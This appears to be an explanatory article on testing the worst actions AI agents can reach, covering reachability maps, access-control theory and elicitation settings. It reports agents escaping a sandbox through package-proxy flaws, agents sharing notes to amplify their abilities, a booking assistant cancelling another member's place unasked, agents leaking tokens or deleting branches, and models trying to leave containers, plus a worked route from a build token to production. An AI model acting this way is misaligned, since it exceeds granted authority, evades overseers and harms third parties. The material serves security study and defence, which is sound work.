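# Ceiling testing of AI agents: finding the actions an agent can reach under adversarial effort

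## What an agent usually does and what it can be made to do

Ceiling testing of AI agents, a descriptive label rather than an established term, is the attempt to find the most serious actions an agent can take when someone or something tries hard to push it past its limits. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Most evaluations measure an agent's average performance on ordinary tasks over many runs, with its usual safeguards on. That average is often what a buyer or manager needs, but they learn very little from it about the worst thing the same agent could do with the same access.

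The gap matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, and usually a person still has to act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, with more than 100 contributors, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on connected systems.

### A coding agent and its surroundings

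A coding agent at a software company might read tickets in which staff and customers report faults, then find the relevant code in the repository (the company's shared store of code and its history). It edits files, runs the tests and submits the change for a developer to review. If the fix needs an outside library, the agent downloads and installs it. Commercial products already work roughly like this. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as writing, testing and debugging code across many files and running commands.

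The model only produces text. To affect anything, it needs a tool, which is a function the surrounding software provides for a task such as opening a ticket, editing a file or running a program. The software carries out the model's request and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. What the agent can affect therefore depends on which tools it has and where they run.

Agents usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain them. The sandbox wall is one kind of boundary, a technical limit on what an agent can touch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two boundaries that a coding agent needs together. Filesystem isolation restricts the agent to certain directories so that it cannot alter sensitive system files, and network isolation restricts its connections to approved servers. An agent under an attacker's influence could send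 out any secret file it can read if it lacked network isolation, or escape the sandbox and reach the network if it lacked filesystem isolation. Traffic from the agent's environment to outside systems is called egress, and a coding agent needs some because packages normally come from the internet.

The agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. A credential's scope also limits what the agent can do. One token might let it only propose changes to a single repository, while another would let it delete every repository the company owns. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents by attacking them, reports in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that companies often leave tokens and keys accessible to tools that don't need them, and that the agent's identity may give it much more authority than its job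 requires.

A routine action and a dangerous one can differ very little, as package installation shows. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which software approves the safer actions in the user's place, and the programmer Simon Willison has reproduced some of its default rules. They let the agent install packages that the project already lists as dependencies, provided the agent has not changed that list during the session. This permission does not cover packages whose names the agent chooses itself, because attackers publish malicious software under names one typo away from those of popular packages. Both kinds of installation use the same tool and network connection, but the second may run a stranger's code on a machine that holds the company's credentials.

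A written instruction such as "never touch the production database" does not put an action out of an agent's reach. ZwillGen found that agents can reinterpret, overwrite or bypass such instructions, and it gives real weight only to controls outside the model's authority. Human approval is also a weaker control than it looks. In a post on containment, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

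### Capability, propensity and reach

Suppose the coding agent works through 1,000 test tickets and never deletes the production database, which holds live customer data. The model may have been unable to work out how, it may have been able to but had no tendency to do so, or it may have tried and failed because no credential in the sandbox opened that database. All three explanations fit the result. If the explanation is the missing credential, the result stops being reassuring once somebody adds one.

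A model's capability is what it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the thing if it "tried". It also separates competence, having the ability, from performance, successfully showing it. Testers only ever observe performance, and an agent can have the competence but still fail for mundane reasons, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a brittle element on a screen (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

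A model's propensities are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion, and reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. In security work, the propensity of most interest is refusal. A May 2026 paper, described by the trade outlet TechInformed, tested eight frontier models in web-based hacking scenarios. Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to any meaningful degree, and the other six almost never did. Some of the scenarios were benign, so refusing was not always the right answer. Still, counting only completed attacks does not distinguish a model that is unable to attack from one that declines to.

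A low propensity is also a poor guarantee once somebody else chooses the prompt. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which was able to write harmful content but usually refused unless users "jailbroke" it with prompts that got around its safeguards.

Reach is what the surroundings let the agent do. Sharkey and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can influence the world. A model that knows how to browse the web cannot do so without an internet connection. Adding one makes many more actions possible without changing the model. Reach also includes whatever the agent can obtain from its starting point. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. For the coding agent,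 the equivalent might be a token left in a configuration file, which gives it access to a second system that nobody intended to connect. An agent's reachable set is all the actions it can bring about, directly or through other systems, for a stated effort and configuration. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI providers has them examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities.

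A single score tends to obscure what an agent can reach. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that a benchmark result describes performance under fixed conditions and leaves out the containment around the model. Containment was what failed in July 2026, when an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability spilled into the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

A much smaller case involves ability, propensity and reach. ZwillGen retells an Australian news story in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book outside the permitted window. Without being told to, it also tried the cancellation function on another member's booking, which moved its user up one place on the waiting list. None of this took remarkable ability. The assistant's propensity was to treat a full class as a technical problem. Its reach came from a booking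 system that let one member's assistant cancel another member's place. Fixing that system would have protected the other member whatever the model's propensity.

Propensity is the hardest of the three to carry over from a test to real use because it depends on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines this problem for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. A company can simulate those counterparties, but they may behave differently in production, and in an open environment the agent might meet any counterparty. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

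### A good average with a disaster in it

Two hypothetical coding agents each work through 10,000 tickets. The first closes 9,999 correctly and wipes the production database on the last one. The second closes 9,500 correctly and submits fixes that don't work for the other 500, which the reviewer rejects. The first agent scores 99.99% on tickets closed and the second scores 95%, but most companies would presumably rather use the second. A test of ordinary size would probably not warn them about the first, because a wipe that happens about once in 10,000 tickets has roughly a 95% chance of not appearing in a trial of 500.

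*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes benchmarks in general because their usual scoring ignores how serious an error is. Deleting a production database and misspelling a command name both count as errors, though the first is vastly worse. The paper also asserts that language models cannot reason, which is far more doubtful, but its point about the severity of errors does not depend on that claim.

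Anthropic has recorded incidents similar to the database example. It keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, and its published examples include an agent that deleted remote branches of a repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. The company attributed all three to overeagerness. These incidents show that the agents were able to take such actions, but not how often to expect them.

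One partial remedy is to grade the harm as well as count the failures. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Because a model assigned the grades and the sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, the mix of severities may not hold for all users. The method still seems a sound way to separate minor failures from serious ones. It is not yet common practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of agent reliability as limited and lacking in standardisation.

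An action's typical rate is how often it occurs on ordinary inputs with the usual safeguards on. The ceiling is the most serious action, or group of actions, in the agent's reachable set. For the first of the two imaginary agents, the typical rate of wiping the database is one in 10,000 tickets, and the ceiling is at least as bad as a wiped database. Better training might lower the rate to one in a million, but the ceiling would stay the same until somebody removed the credential or added another boundary that blocked the action.

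### When each question is the right one

Reliability testers use roughly the inputs that users normally send, because they want to know what users will normally get, while security testers assume that somebody is choosing the inputs deliberately. If one oddly worded ticket in 10,000 leads the coding agent to wipe the database, ordinary customers will rarely trigger it. But an attacker who discovers the wording can file that ticket on purpose and succeed almost every time. Even a careful measurement of the average over ordinary tickets doesn't show what he can do.

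Figures for safeguards need the same care. Willison, who thinks auto mode is an improvement on constant requests for approval, noted that it would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases. Stopping the other 89% helps a lot against accidents, but much less against someone who can keep trying until he finds a case in the 11%. Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can access. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) compares the situation to Quicksort, a sorting method that programmers accept despite its poor worst case, but argues that they should not be as comfortable with a capable system that itself seeks out the edge cases.

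Willison separates two safety problems: agents that do damage by accident, and prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that a third party planted in content it reads. These are hard to divide neatly between reliability testers and security testers, because an agent may look for ways around a block without any attacker involved. No attacker directed the gym assistant or the coding agents in Anthropic's log. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his firm sees models trying to get out of the cloud containers they run in, using keys they have access to. This is one practitioner's remark, without a count of cases. If it is roughly right, an agent that looks for another route whenever something blocks it is already doing part of an attacker's search, and the worst reachable outcome matters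 even where nobody is attacking.

The typical rate is the right measure when failures are small, reversible and frequent enough to add up. A company would use it to decide whether the coding agent saves more time than its reviewers lose, or which of two products to buy. The ceiling is the right measure when a single failure would be impossible to undo, or when the company is deciding whether to give the agent a production credential, open its outbound network access, or let it read tickets from the public.

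People can also make the opposite mistake and read a ceiling as a typical rate. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to development. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they first went public, since agents might soon submit spam apps in bulk. One success is enough to justify that kind of warning, but they acknowledge that it is weak evidence about what the next attempt would bring. They recommend reporting success per dollar, or over many attempts, alongside the best case.

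The vocabulary is unsettled. Siddik uses "maximal" to describe the cyber-capability evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote of capabilities that are "reachable" with moderate elicitation, meaning moderate effort to bring out the most a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues write about "best-case" performance, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to "worst-case" risks. Both terms can apply to the same event. If an agent breaks into a server, someone measuring its skill could call that best-case performance, while the server's owner would see a worst-case outcome.

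"Upper bound" is the most confusing of these terms because writers use it in two senses. Kapoor and colleagues use it for the most that an agent can achieve given enough resources and help with incidental obstacles. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses the strict mathematical sense of a level that the agent certainly cannot exceed, and describes it as well known that tests give only lower bounds on capability. In the strict sense, the iPhone app is a lower bound because it shows that agents can do at least this much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats harm the same way, taking the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst that is possible.

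## Mapping the actions an agent can reach

Tests give only a lower bound on what an agent can reach. To find out what else might be possible, an engineer can map the reachable actions without running the agent, working from a description of which systems surround it, what each one accepts and from whom, and which credentials each one holds. Such a map tends to include actions the agent can't reach.

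### The procedure and a worked example

The engineer first writes down every action of interest in the environment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true. The reachable set starts with only the agent's direct permissions. The engineer adds every action whose preconditions already hold, either from the start or through the effects of actions in the set, and repeats this with the larger set until a full pass adds nothing new. In symbols, R₀ is the set of direct permissions and

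Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {a : every precondition of a holds at the start or is an effect of an action in Rₙ}.

The loop stops at the first n for which Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ, meaning that another pass would add nothing. This final set is called a fixpoint, or the closure of R₀. If the list of actions is finite, the loop must end, because every pass except the last adds at least one action. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that one action can prevent another, as when a botched change takes down a server the agent needs for its next step. This omission can make the set too large but never too small, which is the safer error for security.

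Suppose the coding agent at the software company has direct permission to read tickets, write a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository), and use a package proxy (an internal server that fetches software libraries for machines without an internet connection). Writing a branch triggers a build, in which another server compiles and tests the new code before a developer reviews it. The build holds a deployment token that can change production, the live system customers use. The proxy is supposed to deliver only packages from approved sources, so the agent could reach the open internet through it only if the proxy had a flaw. The engineer marks each link "by design" if the system is meant to work that way and "if a flaw exists" if the link depends on a vulnerability.

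| Pass | Action added | Link | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read tickets | Direct permission | By design |
| Start | Write a branch | Direct permission | By design |
| Start | Use the package proxy | Direct permission | By design |
| 1 | Run its own code in the build | A new branch triggers a build | By design |
| 1 | Reach the open internet | The proxy fetches whatever the agent asks for | If a flaw exists |
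| 2 | Use the deployment token | The build holds the token | By design |
| 3 | Change production | The token's scope covers production | By design |
| 4 | Nothing new | | |

The closure has seven actions, and six of them, including changing production, need no flaw. Nobody decided that the agent should be able to change production, but each link leading there was probably a reasonable decision by somebody. The agent's sandbox also stays intact throughout. If the company takes the token away from builds of unreviewed branches and runs the loop again, the only remaining actions that need no flaw are the three direct permissions and running code in the build. Repairing the proxy instead would remove only the internet connection.

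The link through the proxy has a precedent. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026 through a package proxy, the one service they had permission to contact. They found two previously unknown flaws in it, a request forgery (which makes a server send requests of the caller's choosing) and a privilege escalation. GitLab concludes that an agent that can take over a permitted service can reach everything that service can reach. GitLab sells software for running builds, so it has an interest in the subject, but its conclusion follows from the structure of the case. The map therefore needs an "if a flaw exists" link from every service the agent can contact, including services with no known vulnerability.

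### Permission and authority

The coding agent in the example can change production even though it never receives permission to do so. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how programs can cooperate without fully trusting one another, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the file that lists a computer's user accounts. Bob may not, but he may talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file. The coding agent corresponds to Bob, the build server to Alice, and production to the file.

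An audit of current permissions is easy to do and would miss this. The audit that a company really wants is of eventual authority, but Miller considers an exact calculation intractable because it depends on what every program along the way will do. The workaround is to calculate a larger set that certainly contains the true one. The topology-based bound uses only the pattern of connections and assumes that every program will do anything its permissions allow. The behaviour-based bound also takes into account what some of the programs are known to do. In Miller's notation,

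EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA,

where EA is eventual authority, BA the behaviour-based bound and TA the topology-based bound. If production is absent from either of the larger sets, the agent cannot reach it. If production is present, the answer is only "maybe".

Suppose the company has programmed the build server to release the deployment token only for reviewed code. The topology-based map still lists production, because the agent can contact the build server and the build server holds the token. The behaviour-based map leaves production out, but it is only as reliable as the program that withholds the token. It seems sensible to calculate both maps and to put the most testing effort into the programs that make them differ.

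Miller argues that security researchers relied too much on topology-based analysis, and so "proved" that certain systems could not enforce policies that programmers were already enforcing in them. One such policy was revocation, which means taking back access after granting it. Alice can do this by giving Bob an intermediary that forwards his requests until she switches it off. A company could do the same with its agent by having a small program use the token on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds the token. The agent would still have authority over production, but the company could limit or end that authority.

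Miller's definitions of permission and authority were informal, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal ones in *Permission and Authority Revisited*. Miller's dissertation covers only overt causes, such as messages sent along permitted channels. It leaves out side channels, such as the time a computation takes, which can leak information. An engineer who maps an agent's reachable actions from permissions alone will also miss side channels.

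### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

The loop in the worked example ends because the list of actions is finite. In real systems the list can keep growing, because programs can create new files, accounts and tokens, and an agent may be able to start further agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a program can gain a given permission.

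Their model is an access matrix, a table with a row for every subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for every object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can alter the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a few basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A typical command lets a file's owner give another subject the right to read it. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can lead from a given starting table to a leak.

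Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof represents a Turing machine in the table. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and moves between a finite number of internal states. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position. A command carries out each move of the machine by rewriting these rights, and it creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right representing the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide every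 case of the safety question.

This result is about systems in general, and the question can still be answered for some particular systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single basic operation, though they conceded that such systems are not very realistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but answering it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Miller says the paper shows how easy it is to design rules that make the calculation impossible, and complains that readers often take it to mean that the calculation is never possible.

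The original paper also contained mistakes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and repaired a faulty step in the analysis of single-operation systems, and replaced a faulty argument linking two versions of the safety question. The main result still holds, and they extended it to the version a company would most likely ask, which is whether a specific subject can obtain a specific right over a specific object.

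The loop finishes because the list of actions is fixed. Ignoring deletions would not be enough on its own. Bishop reports in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that Harrison and Ruzzo later showed the safety question stays undecidable even when nothing can be deleted or destroyed. An engineer can keep the list fixed by treating, for example, all the containers an agent might start as a single container with all their combined rights. This exaggerates what the agent can do, but it lets the loop finish and give an answer.

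Another way out is to fix the rules in advance. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in 1976, the year of the undecidability proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. This work became the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph in which labelled arrows stand for rights, and only four rules can change the graph:

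- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can pass any of its own rights to y.
- Create: x can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

The question is quick to answer even though subjects can create as many new things as they like. Snyder (1980) shows in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that if two subjects cooperate and either has a take or grant right over the other, each can obtain any right the other holds. The graph therefore divides into "islands" of subjects that in effect share all their rights, and certain paths through passive objects form "bridges" between islands. A right can spread to a new party only if somebody already has it and a chain of islands and bridges connects that holder to the recipient. An ordinary graph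 search can find such a chain.

In the coding example, the agent's code runs where the build keeps its token, so the agent in effect has a take right over the build. Applying the take rule once gives the agent the build's right to change production. Snyder also defines theft, in which a party acquires a right without any original owner granting it. An owner can still contribute to the theft in other ways, for instance by being tricked. The build server fits this description fairly well, because it doesn't grant the token but does run the code that takes it.

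Snyder also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move, and calls this conspiracy. For a company that runs several agents, this would be the number that have to misbehave together. Knowing this number is more useful than knowing only whether the right can move, because a path that needs one bad agent is presumably more worrying than one that needs five.

Information can also reach users who have no right to read it. Bishop gives the example of a user seeing such a document, and adds rules for tracing these transfers through the graph. In the coding example, suppose production runs the company's public website. An agent that can change production could then publish any data that production can read. Secrets could leave through the website, which is meant to send data out, even if the proxy were perfect and the agent never got its own internet connection.

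The take-grant model is fast partly because it is crude. A subject with a grant right can pass on any right it has, and the model cannot restrict which ones. The thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that the model needs extensions before anyone can use it to look for flaws in existing computer systems.

### Attack graphs

Security engineers usually do this kind of analysis with an attack graph, a diagram whose nodes are facts and actions. Arrows run from each fact to the actions that require it, and from each action to the facts it makes true. An action requires all the facts that point to it, but any one of the actions pointing to a fact is enough to make it true. The rows of the table above are an attack graph in written form.

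An engineer can search the diagram for the shortest route to production, or for the smallest set of links whose removal would cut off every route. In the coding example, that set is the single link between the build and the token. Attack graphs traditionally rely on lists of known vulnerabilities in the installed software. The July escape used flaws that were on no such list, so a graph for a capable agent also needs links for flaws that nobody has found yet. To keep this manageable, the engineer can record which assumed flaws each action depends on. Changing production depends on none, and reaching the internet depends on one.

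### Adding effort to the definition

A closure does not distinguish between easy and hard. It treats a flaw that a beginner could exploit in the same way as one that would take an expert a year to find. To bring in difficulty, let c be the configuration, meaning the model, its tools and credentials, and the safeguards and network rules around it. Let B be a budget for adversarial effort, in money, attempts or working hours. An action a is reachable for effort B if some strategy s that costs at most B brings it about with probability at least ε:

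R(B, ε, c) = {a : there is a strategy s with cost(s) ≤ B and P(a | s, c) ≥ ε}.

The ceiling for effort B is the most serious action, or group of actions, in this set. A larger budget can only add actions to the set, and a higher ε can only remove them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the budget and the threshold matter. To change production, the agent has to get its code running in the build, find and use the token, and then alter the live system. Suppose each step succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, so the agent completes all three in 2.7% of attempts. If an attempt costs $4, a budget of $100 buys 25 attempts, which together have a 49.6% chance of at least one success. With ε set at 50%, changing production is outside the reachable set. A budget of $104 buys one more attempt, which raises the chance to 50.9% and puts the action inside the set. The agent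 is the same in both cases, so a statement about its ceiling means little without the budget, the threshold and the configuration.

"Some strategy" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy in practice, because testers can only try strategies that they devise or the agent generates, and a better one may exist at the same price. A test therefore finds a subset of R(B, ε, c), apart from the statistical uncertainty in estimating a probability from a limited number of runs. If the map is complete, R(B, ε, c) is itself a subset of the closure.

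### Using maps and tests together

A closure may include an action that requires twelve steps and four undiscovered flaws, which no current agent would manage on any realistic budget. If the company treated every entry as an urgent threat, it would be left with an agent that has no useful permissions. Tests correct for this by showing what agents achieve in practice, but they also miss a great deal. With the invented figures above, a set of ten runs of the full task would produce no change to production about 76% of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that the action was out of reach.

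Testers can use the map to design a better test, starting some runs inside the build and others with the token already in hand instead of making the agent complete the whole chain every time. If a step succeeds 30% of the time, all ten of ten runs at that step would fail only about 3% of the time. An agent that starts halfway may behave differently from one that got there by itself, but these runs still show which steps it can complete. At the end of the path, testers can place a canary, a harmless credential or file whose use proves that the agent got there. If no run reaches the canary, the testers keep the entry on the map and note how much effort they spent.

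Test results are also used to correct the map. If an agent reaches a place that is unreachable on the map, the engineer has left out a link, and should add it and run the loop again. Bishop's distinction between safe models and secure systems explains why this happens. A model is "safe" if no sequence of permitted steps leads to the forbidden transfer, but a real system is "secure" only if it also implements the model correctly. Analyzing the map checks safety, but engineers have to test the actual boundary to learn whether a network rule on the map really blocks the connection.

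Outsiders often cannot map the actions an agent can reach, because they don't know which credentials a company's build servers hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators have mostly tested AI developers' models through external interfaces. Even the evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The paper recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine the restrictions on a developer's internal agents and whether the agents can get around them. Examining the restrictions is close to mapping what the agents can reach, and checking whether they can get around them tests that map.

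Research on defences is also poorly connected. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the layer between an agent's decisions and the machine that carries them out. Five propose or evaluate ways of isolating agents, and six deal with access control. None of the eleven compares its mechanism with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. On a map, both kinds of defence remove links: isolation limits which systems the agent can touch, and access control limits what it may do to them. A company that wants to keep its agent away from production can't learn from these papers which works better for the same effort, or whether it needs both. The review is a single-author preprint and its search was not exhaustive, so a comparison may exist elsewhere.

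One study in the review examined 1,709 real denylists (lists of commands that an agent must not run) and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. If only a denylist blocks an action, the link should probably stay on the map with the mark "if a flaw exists". Rashidi also observes that the access-control papers all treat the policy as correct and examine only whether the system enforces it. In the coding example, the system enforces its policy perfectly, so no test of enforcement would find the mistake, which was to give the token to the build.

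## How hard to push: safeguards, compute, attempts and access

In the formula R(B, ε, c), the budget B and the configuration c each cover several choices that testers make before the first run. Two teams that choose differently can report very different ceilings for the same model.

### The settings

Developers usually put several protections between users and a model's full capabilities. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, for release in September 2026, it described three: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), and detection of abuse after the fact. Testers who work with the developer can switch off the classifiers, but the refusals stay because they are part of the model's own behaviour. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran with the classifiers off, so they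 measure only the model's own resistance.

The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before any task, and the harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Small changes to either can matter a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The same instruction may help one model much more than another. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, a rule about getting the user's approval before consequential actions cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from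 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

A model reasons by producing text, which developers count in tokens. These are fragments of words, unrelated to the access tokens in the coding example. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

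In the same study's two hacking tests, many scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. So were three of five models at 100 million tokens in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A single score therefore shows performance at only one budget, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of scores across budgets. They also found that newer models usually do better at large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate the latest model's ability most.

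Returns diminish as agents use more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compares them with making many independent attempts and keeping the best. With that method, every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins ten times in eleven, and those 10 to 1 odds correspond to 400 points. At their peak, the agents gained more than this for each tenfold increase in tokens. Their gains then slowed, and past a certain budget several separate sessions were a better use of tokens than one long session.

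More compute does little to fix some failures. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to improve another AI model by training it further. On easy arithmetic problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, more tokens soon stopped helping if the agent had not started with a suitable strategy. When more compute stops improving results, testers should probably change the strategy or the tools before concluding that the agent has reached its limit.

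A test with few attempts can miss something the agent only occasionally manages to do. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so a test of two or three attempts could easily have missed the ability. Repeated attempts can also help more when the agent learns whether each one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Real intruders often get this kind of feedback, for example when they try a stolen password and see whether it works.

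Agents can also pool their effort without the tester's knowledge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents with separate tasks left one another notes on a shared service in July 2026. OpenAI concluded that this amplified their abilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. If agents can all reach the same service, a limit on each run is a poor measure of the total effort behind the result.

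Testers also choose which tools the agent can use. OpenAI reported that for one set of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI did not tell the agents what they could and could not use the internet for, and later named this as a possible cause of an incident during the tests.

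Testers who have access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further to improve at the task or to stop refusing. Anthropic tested several "helpful-only" versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which lacked the public model's safeguards and harmlessness training.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know. An outsider who files a ticket with the coding agent doesn't know that the build server holds a deployment token, but a former employee might. Testers can imitate the former employee by giving the attacker a description of the network. Attackers also learn from their attempts. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of hostile prompts designed to break its earlier models, and separately against automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their approach. Good results on the fixed set are weaker evidence than good results against the automated attackers,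 because a real attacker would adapt too.

### A ladder of effort

These settings combine into a rough ladder, from a normal run to a test with no AI model in it at all.

| Effort | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs of the product | The typical rate of a failure | What a determined user could bring about |
| Tuned prompts, larger budgets and many attempts, with safeguards on | What a persistent outsider can achieve against these safeguards | What happens once a safeguard fails |
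| Classifiers and other outside safeguards off | Abilities that the safeguards would have blocked | Abilities that the model still refuses to use |
| A model trained to comply, or trained for the task | Ability without refusals | How often the public model would do the same |
| A person or script in the agent's place | What the surroundings prevent, whatever the model's propensity | Whether the agent would find the route itself |

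When a run with safeguards on produces nothing dangerous, the tester can't tell whether the model was too weak or the classifier blocked it. Repeating the run with the classifier off answers this, unless the model refuses. Training the model to comply solves that, but it may damage other skills, which could also make the model fail. These setups are only approximately ordered by how much an attacker can achieve, since a persistent attacker with 100 million tokens and the safeguards on may well achieve more than one with a single short run and the safeguards off.

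The last row is the assume-breach test, which treats the agent as fully hostile. A security engineer starts inside the agent's sandbox with its credentials and tries to get out. In the coding example, she would write a branch, let the build server run her code, and try to use a canary that stands in for the deployment token. If that works, only the agent's good behaviour was protecting production. The result still holds if the company switches models but leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

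A script can repeat the known steps after every change to the system. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that security gaps often come from combinations of seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends that organisations keep attacking their own boundaries with AI agents. OpenAI is also rebuilding its research sandboxes on the assumption that an attacker may already control a workload, service or machine inside them, which applies the assume-breach idea to design as well as testing.

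A human standing in for the agent is not necessarily a harder test than the agent itself. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, by chaining together previously unknown flaws. If an engineer finds no way out, the result shows only that she couldn't find one with the skill and time she had.

### METR's guidelines and current practice

METR, formerly ARC Evals, published early guidelines for elicitation in March 2024. METR wanted scores to represent what a model could do after plausible later improvements, for three reasons. People might fine-tune a model after someone steals or openly releases it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators did not think of. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the specific test but keeps the underlying ability.

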